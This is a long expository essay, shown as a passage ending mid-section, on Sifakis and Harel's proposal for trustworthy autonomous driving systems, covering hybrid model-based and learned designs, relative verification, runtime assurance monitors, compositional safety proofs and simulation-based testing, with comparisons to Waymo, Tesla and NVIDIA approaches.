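# Joseph Sifakis and David Harel on developing trustworthy autonomous systems

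## The paper and its case for combining models with machine learning

An autonomous system is a set of agents and objects in a shared environment whose joint behaviour must meet overall goals with little or no human intervention. Examples include a city's self-driving cars together with the roads and signals around them, smart electricity grids, and automated factories. An agent, such as a car's autopilot, is the part that senses its surroundings, chooses goals and acts. Agents take over work that people used to do, often where a mistake can kill, so passengers and regulators need a reason to trust them.

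In *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (2023), Joseph Sifakis and David Harel ask how engineers could build autonomous systems that people have reason to trust. By their fairly demanding definition, a trustworthy system behaves as expected despite design errors, hardware failures, misuse, attacks and unpredictable events. Engineers have two main ways of building an agent. Model-based design uses explicit mathematical descriptions of the system and its environment, which allow proofs about the system's behaviour. In machine learning, a data-driven component, usually a neural network, learns its behaviour from examples. An end-to-end autopilot uses learning for the whole process from sensor data to driving decisions, with no separately designed module for each function. Sifakis and Harel argue that neither approach is enough alone, and propose a hybrid design in which learned components,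 mainly for perception, provide input to model-based decision-making.

### The authors and the "Autonomics" articles

Sifakis and Harel both built their reputations on model-based methods, which gives some weight to their view that those methods fall short. Sifakis founded the Verimag laboratory near Grenoble and shared the 2007 Turing Award for model checking. In model checking, a program searches every state that a model of a system can reach, and either confirms a stated property or returns a run that violates it. Harel, of the Weizmann Institute in Israel, wrote an early paper on reactive systems with Amir Pnueli in 1985. A reactive system keeps responding to its environment, whereas an ordinary program computes an answer and stops. Harel later worked on live sequence charts, a visual language for describing behaviour as scenarios, and on a tool that executes the charts.

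The argument developed over several years, starting with Sifakis's *Autonomous Systems* (2018), which split an agent into five functions. Assaf Marron, a colleague of Harel's at Weizmann, then joined Sifakis and Harel to write *Autonomics* (2019). It called for a shared, publicly available engineering foundation for autonomous systems, a missing discipline that the three named "autonomics". The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the article in 2020, and the three followed it with a shorter version, *Creating a Foundation for Next-Generation Autonomous Systems* (2021). Sifakis and Harel submitted the paper discussed here in April 2022. The journal accepted a revision that June and published it in April 2023.

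In earlier articles, Harel and colleagues held that the choice between models and learning was not the central issue. Even if researchers solved every open problem in machine learning, or engineers did without learning altogether, nobody would yet know how to write down what a cleaning robot should do about a fragile object in its way. The 2023 paper still raises this problem but devotes far more space to how model-based and learned components could fit together.

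### One cycle of a self-driving car

Sifakis and Harel explain the five functions with a street scene: three other vehicles, a pedestrian and a traffic light.

The cycle starts with perception, which sorts camera images and other signals into known concepts ("car", "pedestrian", "lights") with positions and speeds. Sifakis and Harel consider neural networks the best technology for this job. Reflection then uses these results to build a model of the situation, which must be updated as the street changes. The model has variables for the state of the car and of each obstacle, and includes the actions that each could perform next.

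Goal management then picks a compatible subset of goals for the current situation from a fixed set. Goals can be negative, such as avoiding a collision, or positive, such as comfort, saving fuel or reaching the destination. Planning turns the chosen goals into commands for the brakes, accelerator and steering wheel, and the cycle repeats. Each cycle may last about a tenth of a second, so an hour's drive takes about 36,000 cycles. Most goals are still unfinished when a cycle ends, so new goals must be compatible with those in progress.

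The fifth function, knowledge management, maintains a repository that the other four use. Once perception has identified a car's type, for example, the repository can supply that type's top speed and acceleration, so reflection can make better predictions. The repository can also gain new concepts and goals over time. In the 2018 and 2019 versions, the fifth function was "self-adaptation", the ability to change goals and planning through learning. Knowledge management is broader because stored knowledge now supports perception as well as decisions.

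Sifakis and Harel use this scheme to distinguish automation from autonomy. A thermostat or a lift receives unambiguous digital data and pursues a simple goal through a fixed policy, so it needs none of the five functions. Sifakis had illustrated the difference in 2018 with a series of examples. A thermostat is a two-state machine that switches at a minimum and a maximum temperature. A chess robot must interpret pictures of a board and choose among strategies, but the board does not change while it does so. A football robot must perform the same tasks in real time, and a robot car must also handle a changing set of other agents and traffic rules that are hard to formalise. At that time he counted an agent as autonomous if it used at least one of the functions. The 2023 paper describes autonomy as the result of all five together, a stricter test that many machines sold as autonomous would fail.

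Sifakis and Harel argue that, in practice, this distinction means driver assistance cannot simply evolve into autonomy. The engineering body SAE International grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5. Sifakis and Harel see a break, rather than another gradual step, between level 2, where a driver remains responsible and the software assists, and level 3, where the autopilot drives. Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, has come to the same view from experience. Its engineers call the gradual improvement of a driver-assistance system "a false summit" in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

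### Why models alone fall short

ISO 26262, carmakers' standard for the functional safety of electronics, builds on a procedure called the V-model. Engineers work down the left arm of the V, splitting the requirements for the whole system into requirements for subsystems and then for components. They then work up the right arm, testing the components, then the assemblies, then the whole. Sifakis and Harel object that this procedure assumes the requirements are known at the start, can be stated clearly, and divide neatly among the parts. Even ordinary complex systems rarely meet these conditions, because engineers build them by modifying older ones, and much of the software industry has moved to methods in which design and coding proceed together. They add that nobody has yet found a rigorous replacement for the V-model.

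A learned component makes matters worse. Harel and Marron give the example of a rule that the brakes must act when the car senses a stationary obstacle less than a second away. (They write "stopping time", but presumably mean the time left before impact.) An engineer can implement that rule as a component in several ways, but it is unclear where the rule would go in a network that has learned to avoid collisions from good and bad examples, or how anyone would check that the network obeys it. The network also cannot be divided into parts with known functions, as a conventional design can, so engineers cannot easily trace a fault or predict what a change will affect.

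It helps to see what a model buys where one exists. In 2018 Sifakis described planning on a graph whose nodes are states of the environment. Some arrows between nodes are controllable actions (the car brakes), and others are uncontrollable (a pedestrian steps out). A plan is a part $P$ of the graph that meets three conditions:

- $P$ contains no bad state;
- every uncontrollable arrow that starts in $P$ also ends in $P$;
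- suitable controllable actions lead to the target state.

If an algorithm finds such a $P$ and the graph is right, nothing other road users do can force the car into a bad state. On a street, however, the graph is effectively infinite and keeps changing. If the car has five options at each step and all other road users together have ten, then ten steps, or one second of driving, give about $50^{10}$ branches, roughly a hundred million billion. Real planners therefore look only a short way ahead and rely on heuristics, which weakens the guarantee.

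Systems with several agents raise a further difficulty. Model checking works well on a fixed set of components, but when their number can vary, as it does in traffic, the general problem is undecidable, even if each component has only finitely many states. This means no algorithm can determine, for every such system, whether a property holds regardless of how many components take part. Sifakis and Harel also give the example of four cars that reach a four-way stop together. Each must give way to the car on its right, and each has a car on its right, so nobody moves. The deadlock results from how the four cars interact. Each car is behaving safely, and a proof that it never causes a collision would still hold.

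They conclude that formal verification of the global properties of autonomous systems is not feasible, but the theorem supports a weaker claim. Undecidability means that no single procedure works for all systems. Someone could still prove that one particular rule for crossing a junction never deadlocks, and model checking would find the four-car deadlock at once. The more serious obstacle is probably that nobody has a complete set of rules for traffic with people in it, as described in the V-model discussion.

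The four-way stop also has a rough counterpart on real streets. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, September 2026) describes a fleet of robotaxis that blocked an intersection for hours, each following its own program. Sifakis blames the cars' route optimisation, but the press report he cites is about Waymo cars during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. The example is therefore clearer evidence of a collective failure than of the cause he gives.

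### Why learning alone falls short

Sifakis and Harel make two arguments against end-to-end learning, the first of which concerns evidence. They argue that nobody can explain why a large network made a given decision, and that no rigorous technique exists for validating a system made only of such networks. Certifying authorities for critical systems expect conclusive evidence based on models, and an end-to-end autopilot has no model to examine. They acknowledge that one can in principle derive a mathematical description of a network's behaviour, because the arithmetic inside it is fully known, and they cite promising results for networks built from simple piecewise-linear units. Whether such methods can cope with networks large enough to drive a car is still an open question.

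The other part of the argument concerns common sense. In July 2021 a video circulated of a Tesla whose Autopilot mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. According to Sifakis and Harel, a person could never make this error, because people check what they see against what they know, including that traffic lights do not hang in the sky. Human understanding works both from the senses up to concepts and from concepts back down, while machine learning, they say, works only upward. A driver recognises a stop sign half covered in snow because the visible part fits the known size, colour and place of stop signs, whereas a neural network needs training examples for every kind of weather.

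The moon example is weak evidence against end-to-end driving. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, recalls in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that the company used to work on an explicit, modular design, and the article dates the switch to an end-to-end one to only "a couple of years ago". The car almost certainly ran the modular system in 2021, so the mistake arose in learned perception that fed separately engineered decisions. That is close to the arrangement that Sifakis and Harel recommend. A hybrid design would avoid the mistake only if it also checked the perception output against a map or other stored knowledge. Sifakis now includes such a check in his 2026 architecture, where the perception module tests whether a traffic light is consistent with the car's position and discards or flags the data if it is not.

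### What the builders of end-to-end autopilots reply

Elluswamy abandoned the modular design because "codifying human values was really difficult". This difficulty challenges a central part of the hybrid proposal, which relies on explicit decision-making where Tesla's engineers could not write the rules. Harel and colleagues partly conceded this in 2019, when they doubted that anyone could prescribe in advance, even in ordinary language, what a system with many competing goals should do. A network trained on human driving avoids this problem by copying the compromises that drivers make. Understanding AI reports that Wayve, a British developer, also says a single network adapts more easily to new cities.

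The most developed reply comes from the chip maker NVIDIA. In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), its researchers argue that separate modules force engineers to design the interfaces by hand, while joint training lets data shape the whole system. They also admit that systems trained by imitation remain brittle in rare, dangerous situations, where examples are few and the system has little grasp of cause and effect.

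Their remedy is to make the network reason in words before it acts. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, receives the camera pictures and the car's recent motion, then writes a short explanation that links something in the scene to a driving decision. A second network then produces a path for the next six seconds. The model first learns to drive by imitation, then learns from examples of driving paired with causal explanations, and finally goes through reinforcement learning, in which it tries out answers and receives rewards. One reward comes from a simple rule-based program that compares the stated intention with the path. If the text describes braking but the path has the car speeding up, the reward is zero.

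The gains were largest on difficult scenes, where the researchers wanted them. On a set of these scenes, the average error of the best of six proposed paths was 0.868 metres, compared with 0.994 for a version of the same small model that produced paths without explanations. On the broader test set, the error fell only from 0.834 to 0.794 metres. In simulation, where the model's actions change what happens next, the car left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. The whole computation takes 99 milliseconds, about the tenth of a second that Sifakis and Harel allow for a cycle. NVIDIA also kept its test regions separate from its training regions, so the criticism in *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) that geographic overlap inflates the scores of end-to-end systems does not apply to these results.

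This only partly meets the demand for explanation. The researchers found that before the reinforcement stage, the model could cite causes that were not in the scene and give reasons that contradicted its own path. Reinforcement learning improved the agreement between reasoning and action by 37%, but agreement does not show that the reasoning explains the action. The network that draws the path takes in the processed camera images as well as the written reasons, so a path can match the text without following from it. The text gives an engineer something useful to read and cross-check, but not proof. The 35% lower rate of leaving the road is relative to another network, so it sets no upper limit on the danger.

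### Whether Waymo was ever end-to-end

Sifakis and Harel name Waymo and NVIDIA, without citing a source, as companies with end-to-end solutions "based solely on ML". NVIDIA is a fair example, but the description does not fit Waymo's own account of its system. In *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo's engineers distinguish their system from both pure end-to-end and modular designs. They train it as a whole, and its parts exchange information in learned numerical form. But the system also produces explicit objects, attributes and road layouts that other software can inspect, and a separate onboard layer verifies each path before the car follows it.

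That account describes the 2025 system, and the paper dates from 2022, but Waymo's later description of the earlier period still makes the label doubtful. In 2026 the company said the early industry relied on many specialised modules, with separate ones for pedestrians, cars and traffic lights, until the "modular spaghetti" became impossible to maintain. Waymo has since merged them into fewer, larger models but refused to merge everything into one. It has a commercial interest in giving this account. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, warns of the risks in competitors' single end-to-end systems and says that even the largest models still hallucinate.

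So the paper misdescribes Waymo, its best-known example, in a way that helps its main thesis. Waymo, whose cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a driver, rejects the pure end-to-end autopilot for much the same reason as Sifakis and Harel, that it is hard to understand how such a system makes decisions. But Waymo has not adopted their alternative either. Its neural networks propose the paths, and it describes the layer that checks them as "AI-based" too, although that layer enforces physical limits and traffic laws.

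Sifakis now describes a gradual shift from end-to-end designs, which he says the car industry adopted very early, towards modular ones. Developers of self-driving systems describe the opposite shift. Tesla went from modules to one network, Waymo went from many modules to a few, and the NVIDIA researchers describe a "paradigm shift" from modular to end-to-end driving. But explicit structure keeps returning inside the learned systems, as written reasons at NVIDIA and as inspectable objects at Waymo, which supports Sifakis.

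### Language, common sense and scale

In 2022 Sifakis and Harel thought that joining sensory data to a rich store of symbolic knowledge was probably the hardest problem of all. As evidence they cited the poor progress in getting machines to analyse the meaning of natural language. That evidence was out of date by the time it appeared in print. The journal accepted the paper in June 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Language models have since become fluent in ordinary language and gained a good deal of everyday knowledge in the process.

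Some cars now use part of that knowledge. In 2019 Harel and colleagues listed police instructions, spoken or signalled, among the things that human drivers handle routinely but that would be hard for machines. Waymo now uses a vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, to interpret an officer's hand signals at the scene of a collision. In another Waymo example, a vehicle is burning beside a physically clear lane, and the model can prompt the car to turn round. This is the downward path from concepts to perception that Sifakis and Harel found missing, and it came from more learning, with no symbolic store of knowledge. Waymo finds such models too slow for real-time control and weak in spatial awareness, so it uses them to supply hints to a faster system.

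Sifakis now grants that machines interpret images, speech and text with near-human proficiency. He does not accept that reasoning will emerge if developers keep adding data, computing power and parameters. He calls this a "technically unfounded gamble" that is also a business strategy for companies that can afford it. He cites only a personal communication for the phrase and offers no experiment. Since 2024, learned models have begun to work through long problems in mathematics and programming, which is evidence against him on the narrow question of whether they can reason. He could answer that making models bigger was not enough, because developers also used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. That is true, but reinforcement learning is still machine learning, and its results also improve with more computing power.

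He has a better argument, which does not depend on scale. Sifakis separates transient goals, such as reaching a destination, from invariant goals, which must hold at every moment, such as never hitting anything. Reinforcement learning maximises an average reward, so it can serve transient goals, but it cannot guarantee an invariant one. The reward for path quality in *Alpamayo-R1* shows what he means:

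$$r = \lambda_1 \lVert x - x^{*} \rVert^2 + \lambda_2\,[\text{collision}] + \lambda_3 J$$

Here $x$ is the proposed path, $x^{*}$ is the path a human driver took, $J$ measures jerky motion, and the $\lambda$s are weights. The collision term is 1 if the path hits something and 0 otherwise. In training, a crash therefore adds a finite penalty to the same sum as jerky motion does. A large weight on the collision term makes crashes rare in the situations that training covers, but does not guarantee that they will be rare in others.

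## How the combined design works

Sifakis and Harel divide the model-based decision-making in their hybrid design into three levels, which work on different time scales and use different maps.

### One overtaking manoeuvre on three levels

Suppose a self-driving car comes up behind a slow lorry on a motorway. The top level handles long-term goals, such as finishing the trip or saving fuel. Its map is a plain road network with the route marked, and shows only that the car stays on this road for another 30 km, so the lorry will delay it. The middle level handles medium-term goals, which are manoeuvres. Its map shows lanes, the entrances and exits of junctions, and the traffic rules for each. The software can use this map to work out that there is a second lane and no exit coming up, and plan to pull out, pass and pull back in. The bottom level handles short-term goals, namely keeping a safe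 distance and following the planned path. Its map merges sensor data with stored detail and changes from one cycle to the next.

Commands pass down through the levels and observations pass up. Overtaking, for example, requires more speed, and the new speed must be compatible with the path the bottom level is following. If the sensors detect a car approaching fast in the other lane, the middle level has to postpone the manoeuvre.

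Sifakis and Harel consider the middle level, which includes maneuvers such as overtaking, the hardest. Keeping a distance or following a path is a standard control theory problem, with goals that engineers can write as formulas. Route planning tolerates mistakes, because a car that misses an exit can take the next one. Overtaking lasts several seconds and depends on what other drivers do in the meantime, and halfway through, the car cannot simply return to where it was.

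Before the paper, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had proposed a layered architecture called 4D/RCS, though Sifakis and Harel doubt that anyone has fully applied it beyond modest demonstrations. The architecture is attractive because engineers can verify each driving skill separately, but they would still have to show that the skills together produce safe driving.

### Relative verification

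Any proof about the three levels assumes that the map is accurate, but learned perception helps build the map, and nobody can formally verify that perception. Sifakis and Harel therefore propose relative verification, in which engineers prove the non-learned parts correct on the assumption that the learned parts are correct. For the overtaking car, they might prove that it never hits another vehicle if the map shows every vehicle within 150 metres, accurate to half a metre.

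When perception misses a motorcycle, the controller still brakes correctly for every object on its map, so the statement is still true. But it no longer applies, because the motorcycle is not on the map.

Someone also has to define what "correct" means for a perception network, and Sifakis and Harel presume that the definition would be a statement about probabilities. As a rough example, if perception makes a dangerous error in one cycle out of a million, the chance of at least one such error in the 36,000 cycles of an hour's drive could be as high as 3.6%. The crash rate would be lower, since many such errors would last a tenth of a second and hurt nobody. Proving the rest of the software correct would not reduce the 3.6% figure.

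### From lists of hazards to a monitor

In conventional safety engineering, engineers list in advance what can go wrong, then design ways to detect, contain and recover from each hazard. This works well for a failed brake sensor, but Sifakis and Harel think it is hopeless for traffic in general. They cite a 2007 typology from the US road safety agency that lists 37 kinds of pre-crash situation, many of them caused by chance events or by people and animals. They also cite a 2017 analysis of fully automated driving that lists 176 hazards in nine categories.

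The counts alone do not prove much, since a large engineering team could work through 176 hazards one at a time. Combinations are harder to handle because the hazards form 15,400 pairs and 893,200 groups of three, and the right response to one hazard (brake hard for a child) may be wrong when another is present (a lorry close behind). The list also contains only the hazards that somebody thought of.

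Runtime assurance avoids the list, because it reacts to dangerous behaviour whatever the cause. It works in five steps:

1. An untrusted system, which may be a neural network or a whole autopilot, controls the car.
2. A trusted monitor checks the system's output against a few essential properties.
3. If the monitor detects a violation, it triggers a switch that replaces this output with that of a trusted system.
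4. The trusted system provides a minimal service that keeps the car safe, such as braking to a stop.
5. Once the monitor finds that the untrusted system has recovered, it switches back.

If engineers write the properties in linear temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must hold always, at the next step or eventually, existing techniques can generate the monitor automatically.

### A braking example

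"The car has not hit anything" is a useless property to monitor, because a violation comes too late to fix. The monitor has to check whether the trusted system could still prevent the collision. Take a car that travels at $v = 20$ m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at $b = 5$ m/s². If a delay of $\tau = 0.1$ s passes before the brakes act, the car needs

$$d_{\min} = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b} = 2 + 40 = 42 \text{ metres.}$$

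Now suppose perception reports the obstacle late, when it is only $d$ metres away. The monitor reacts at once and the trusted system brakes as hard as it can, but the car still hits the obstacle at a speed of $\sqrt{v^2 - 2b(d - v\tau)}$.

| Distance when reported | Time lost | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 42 m | none | car stops just in time |
| 40 m | 0.1 s | 16 km/h |
| 37 m | 0.25 s | 25 km/h |
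| 30 m | 0.6 s | 39 km/h |
| 22 m | 1 s | 51 km/h |

If the system loses one cycle, the vehicle hits the obstacle at 16 km/h instead of stopping. Engineers can add a safety margin, which causes more unnecessary emergency braking, but no margin helps with an obstacle that the perception system never detects. Runtime assurance therefore protects much better against bad decisions than against bad perception. The monitor could have its own sensors, but the guarantee would then depend on them.

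### Did Simplex shut the system down?

Sifakis and Harel present runtime assurance as an extension of the older Simplex architecture, which they say responds to a hazard by directing the system to a fail-safe state and shutting it down. This does not match the article they cite, Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), which calls the approach "forward recovery", meaning getting past a fault and carrying on. Crenshaw's *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (2008), a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes the 2001 architecture as one that switches between a high-assurance controller and a high-performance controller. Simplex therefore already had a trusted system that takes over, so runtime assurance looks very much like Simplex itself.

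A Simplex design can stop a vehicle, among other things. Crenshaw applied the architecture to the vision system of a laboratory testbed, where nine cars sometimes ran into each other. In trials, the new version reported cars correctly at least 99% of the time. It also reported a confidence level for each location, so that other software could stop a car whose position was uncertain. This partly addresses the perception problem, but it fails when the vision system reports high confidence in a wrong result.

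The switch needs a precise condition. In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues base the condition on a "recoverable region", the set of states from which the provably safe controller guarantees recovery. In the braking example, the region contains every combination of speed and distance with $d \ge v\tau + v^2/2b$.

### A construction with proofs

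Sifakis and his Verimag colleague Marius Bozga have worked out the model-based half of the design in detail. *Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Bozga and Sifakis, 2022) begins with a simplified world in which a central coordinator assigns each car a stretch of free road ahead. It uses assume-guarantee contracts, under which a component guarantees a result if its surroundings meet a condition. Let $f$ be the length of a car's free space and $B(v)$ its braking distance at speed $v$.

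- **The car's contract:** if $B(v) \le f$ at the start of a cycle, the car moves forward some distance $\delta$ and ends at a speed $v'$ such that $\delta + B(v') \le f$.
- **The coordinator's contract:** if the free spaces do not overlap and every car has stayed inside its own, the coordinator assigns new spaces that do not overlap, without taking back any road that a car still had ahead of it.

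Each contract guarantees what the other assumes. If the conditions hold in the first cycle, they hold in every later one, so no two cars collide, however many there are.

In the braking example, this scheme lets a car at 20 m/s with 42 m of free space hold its speed for another tenth of a second, because it uses 2 m and keeps the 40 m it needs to stop. The car may not accelerate at 2.5 m/s², because that would require about 43 m. If the free space has not grown by the next cycle, the car must brake.

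Bozga and Sifakis then translate traffic rules into limits on free space, so that an approaching car's free space ends at the stop sign. At an all-way stop, the car that has waited longest goes first, and a fixed ranking of the entrances settles ties. The ranking prevents the four-car deadlock that Sifakis and Harel describe. Larger jams remain possible, for example when cars fill a roundabout and none can leave. The 2022 method rules them out only if the number of cars on every loop of road stays below a calculated capacity, and even then guarantees only that at least one car is moving somewhere. The correctness proof does not cover the traffic-light rule. The two simulated examples had 5 and 18 cars.

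Real streets have no such coordinator, and Bozga and Sifakis (2024), in *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems*, do without one. Each car works out its own free space from what it can see and from the rules on right of way. Every situation belongs to one of three types: following a road, merging or crossing. At a merge or crossing, the car first approaches cautiously enough to stop, and goes ahead only when a clearance condition holds. For joining a priority road, the condition is

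$$V_a t + B(V_a) \le d_a.$$

Here $t$ is the time the joining car needs, $d_a$ is the distance of the nearest approaching car from the merging point, and $V_a$ is the speed limit on the approaching car's road. If $t$ is 4 s, the limit is 20 m/s and cars brake at 5 m/s², $d_a$ must be at least 80 + 40 = 120 m. When no car is in view, the software assumes there is one at the edge of the view, travelling at the speed limit. This is a sound way to handle cars that are out of sight, but it does not help when perception misses a car that is in view.

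The main theorem is compositional. If the policy for each type of situation is safe, then driving through any sequence of them is safe too, on any route and with any number of cars. This is a strong result. The 2023 paper called formal verification of such global properties infeasible, though it left open that engineers might build systems to be correct from the start. The theorem needs four conditions, which Bozga and Sifakis call "mild":

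- Merges and junctions are far enough apart for a car to deal with one at a time.
- The limit of a car's view never moves backwards along the road, and a car at the entrance to a junction can see all of it.
- Speed-limit signs are well separated, and limits never rise on the way to a junction.
- The control cycle is short enough, for example 0.2 s where the lowest speed limit is 5 km/h.

A fog bank, or a van that pulls across the view, can break the second condition. The proof also assumes that the vehicle perceives its surroundings correctly and that everyone obeys the rules. If the approaching driver in the merging example is travelling at 25 m/s, after four seconds they have 20 m of road left but need 62.5 m to stop. The model's only obstacles are vehicles and signals, so it leaves out pedestrians.

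Overtaking consists of two lane changes. Before pulling out, the car checks that it could stop behind the next vehicle in the new lane, and that a vehicle coming up from behind could stop in time even at the speed limit. At a limit of 30 m/s (108 km/h), this second check requires a gap of 90 m. Such gaps are rare in dense traffic, so the car may spend a long time behind the lorry. In their proof, Bozga and Sifakis go through yield signs, traffic lights and all-way stops case by case, but give no separate case for lane changes. The conditions also don't seem to cover overtaking on a two-way road, because the proof relies on vehicles ahead never moving towards the car.

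### An independent method from Maryland

A group at the University of Maryland has arrived at a similar combination without citing Sifakis and Harel. In *IDDMBSE* (integrated data-driven and model-based systems engineering), Baras, Damera and colleagues (2026) describe a method for building autonomous machines and apply it to ground robots. They keep the V-model, which Sifakis and Harel want to escape, and add data-driven work at every step. They calculate first, then use simulation for what calculation cannot settle. When they chose sensors for a robot, calculation reduced 8,192 possible combinations to 92, and they simulated only 7 of those.

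Baras and colleagues combine formal proof, statistical testing and runtime monitoring for verification. In one demonstration, an optimiser planned routes for three robots under formal specifications. When the group scored the paths the robots actually took, one path had slightly violated its specification, which the planning stage alone would not have revealed.

Baras and colleagues' most useful addition is a statistical technique called conformal prediction, which they apply to perception. Relative verification assumes that perception is correct. Engineers measure a detector's errors on labelled examples, then enlarge the box around each detected object so that it covers the true object with a chosen probability, say 95%. The planner avoids the enlarged boxes. This supplies the kind of probabilistic definition of "correct" that Sifakis and Harel left open. But the probability depends on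 how closely the labelled examples resemble what the robot meets later, and an object that the detector misses has no box to enlarge. The demonstration used simulated off-road terrain, with no road traffic. The method's runtime monitors only raise alarms, and Baras and colleagues describe no trusted system that takes over.

### How much has to be model-based

Sifakis and Harel write that complexity has "defeated" traditional model-based techniques. Yet their decision-maker is model-based, and they insist that engineers also develop the trusted parts of runtime assurance from models. There is little contradiction for the monitor. Nobody can model all of traffic, but a monitor that checks braking distance needs only the car's speed, its braking power and the distance to the nearest obstacle. The trusted system needs more, because stopping in lane is easy to model but can be dangerous on a motorway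 or a level crossing. Finding a better place to stop requires some of the understanding of the scene that made the original problem hard.

The requirement that trusted parts be model-based may also be too strict. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) shows that checks during operation can replace advance proof that the backup controller is safe, so the backup could itself be a neural network. These checks still need a model to predict where the car will go, but that model is far smaller than a model of traffic.

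The contradiction is real for the decision-maker. Its middle level has to anticipate other road users, and the 2024 proof relies on assuming that there are no perception faults, rule-breaking or pedestrians, which are much of what makes traffic complex. But runtime assurance does not require a model-based decision-maker. Sifakis and Harel allow the untrusted system to be a neural network, so engineers could put a monitor and a trusted fallback around an end-to-end autopilot. They would lose the proofs about merging and crossing, but would need far fewer explicit rules. With either kind of decision-maker, a car at 20 m/s would still hit the obstacle that perception reported at 30 metres.

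## Validation by simulation and testing

In a hybrid design, proofs and monitors each cover only part of one car. To check a whole autonomous system, Sifakis and Harel see no realistic option except simulation and testing, whether engineers built the agents from models, data or both. A proof would need a usable model of the learned parts and would have to account for a changing number of road users. Dangerous situations arise too rarely in tests on real roads, and nobody can safely recreate them there on purpose. Testing can show that a system breaks a rule, but not that it always follows the rule.

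### From a traffic rule to a verdict

The test set-up consists of three programs. One of them, the simulator, runs a model of the traffic that includes a map, the vehicles on it and the autopilots that drive them. In each cycle it gives every autopilot information about its surroundings, collects the resulting movements and calculates the new configuration. A configuration records the state and map position of every vehicle and object, because a car in front of a stop sign must follow different rules from the same car on an open road.

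A scenario generator steers the traffic towards situations worth testing. It has to adapt each scenario during the run, because a car with collision avoidance will not follow a script that tells it to accelerate into the car ahead. A monitor checks each new configuration against formal rules and sends its results back to the generator, which uses them to choose further tests.

Take the rule that a car must not enter a junction on red, one of four rules in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2024). In temporal logic it could look like this:

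$$\forall c\;\forall j:\;\; \mathbf{G}\,\big[\,\big(\neg\,\mathrm{in}(c,j)\wedge \mathbf{X}\,\mathrm{in}(c,j)\big)\rightarrow \mathbf{X}\,\neg\,\mathrm{red}(c,j)\,\big]$$

Here $c$ is any car, $j$ is any junction, $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every step", and $\mathbf{X}$ means "at the next step". If a car is outside a junction at one step and inside it at the next, its light must not be red at that next step. A car that entered on yellow may still be inside when the light turns red.

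The software first replaces the "for all" with one copy of the rule for each pair of car and junction in the run, so two cars at one junction give two copies. It then converts each copy into a small automaton with the states "outside", "inside" and "violated", which makes one move per simulated cycle. Suppose the light turns yellow at time zero and stays yellow for three seconds.

| Time | Light | Car A | Automaton for A | Car B | Automaton for B |
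|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 s | yellow | in the junction | inside | before the line | outside |
| 3.0 s | red | in the junction | inside | before the line | outside |
| 3.1 s | red | in the junction | inside | in the junction | violated |

At 3.1 seconds both cars are in the junction under a red light, and they differ only in the previous state of their automata. Car B has failed permanently, because nothing it does later can undo the violation. Car A has passed so far but could still fail later. Sifakis and Harel also allow properties with a deadline, such as clearing the junction within five seconds, and a finite run can show whether these hold or fail.

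### Realism and a well-defined state

Sifakis and Harel set three requirements for a simulator. It must be realistic, both in its graphics and in how things move. It must have what they call semantic awareness, meaning that other software can extract an explicit configuration from it and evaluate predicates such as "in the junction". It must also work at several scales, because a coarse simulation is enough to check that a car completes its trip, but simulating braking requires fine physical detail.

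Realism and semantic awareness are hard to combine. Industrial simulators often run on game engines, which were built to produce convincing images, so their developers had no reason to provide a formal state. A deeper problem is that a useful configuration includes only what appears in the rules. Rain does not appear in the red-light rule, but it lengthens braking distances, so two runs can start from the same formal configuration and end with different verdicts.

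### Counting what the tests have covered

Software testers often measure coverage as the share of a program's lines that their tests execute. This measure doesn't work for driving, because a typical neural network performs the same arithmetic on every image, so a single picture of an empty road could execute all its code. Testers could instead measure the share of requirements or traffic situations they have tried, but nobody has a complete list of either. Simulated mileage doesn't solve this problem, because many of the miles may repeat the same easy conditions.

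Sifakis and Harel suggest grouping scenarios that should get the same verdict and testing one from each group, which they call metamorphic testing. Suppose a car follows another at a safe distance, and five more cars are driving in lanes that do not affect it. If each of the five can be in any of ten positions, there are 100,000 scenarios, and one test could cover them all. A related method groups configurations by how vehicles constrain one another under the traffic rules. Three cars in a row in one lane then form the same pattern anywhere on the map, provided their speeds and distances are similar.

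The saving depends on the autopilot treating the grouped scenarios alike, and testers of a learned autopilot would want to check whether it does. Metamorphic testing is usually more careful, since testers run both related cases and treat an unexpected difference as a fault.

### Four modular autopilots

Li and colleagues reduced the number of tests by looking for the hardest cases. They used Bozga and Sifakis's three types of situation (following a road, merging and crossing) and relied on the compositional theorem to extend the results from these situations to a whole journey. They argued that in each type an autopilot mainly has to deal with two other vehicles, one arriving on a conflicting route and one ahead on its own route. Li and colleagues left out road-following as the easiest type and tested merging at a yield sign, changing lanes, crossing at a yield sign and crossing at traffic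 lights.

Critical configuration testing concentrates on the distances at which it becomes safe for a car to go instead of waiting. Besides the braking distance $B(v)$, it needs two functions for each autopilot: the time $T(v,x)$ and final speed $W(v,x)$ when the car accelerates from speed $v$ over a distance $x$. Suppose the tested car approaches a merge at speed $v$ and is exactly $x = B(v)$ away, so it can only just stop. If the speed limit on the main road is $V$, the critical distances are

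$$x_a = V\,T(v,x) + B(V), \qquad x_f = B\big(W(v,x)\big),$$

where $x_a$ is how far the arriving vehicle is from the merge and $x_f$ is how far beyond the merge the vehicle ahead is.

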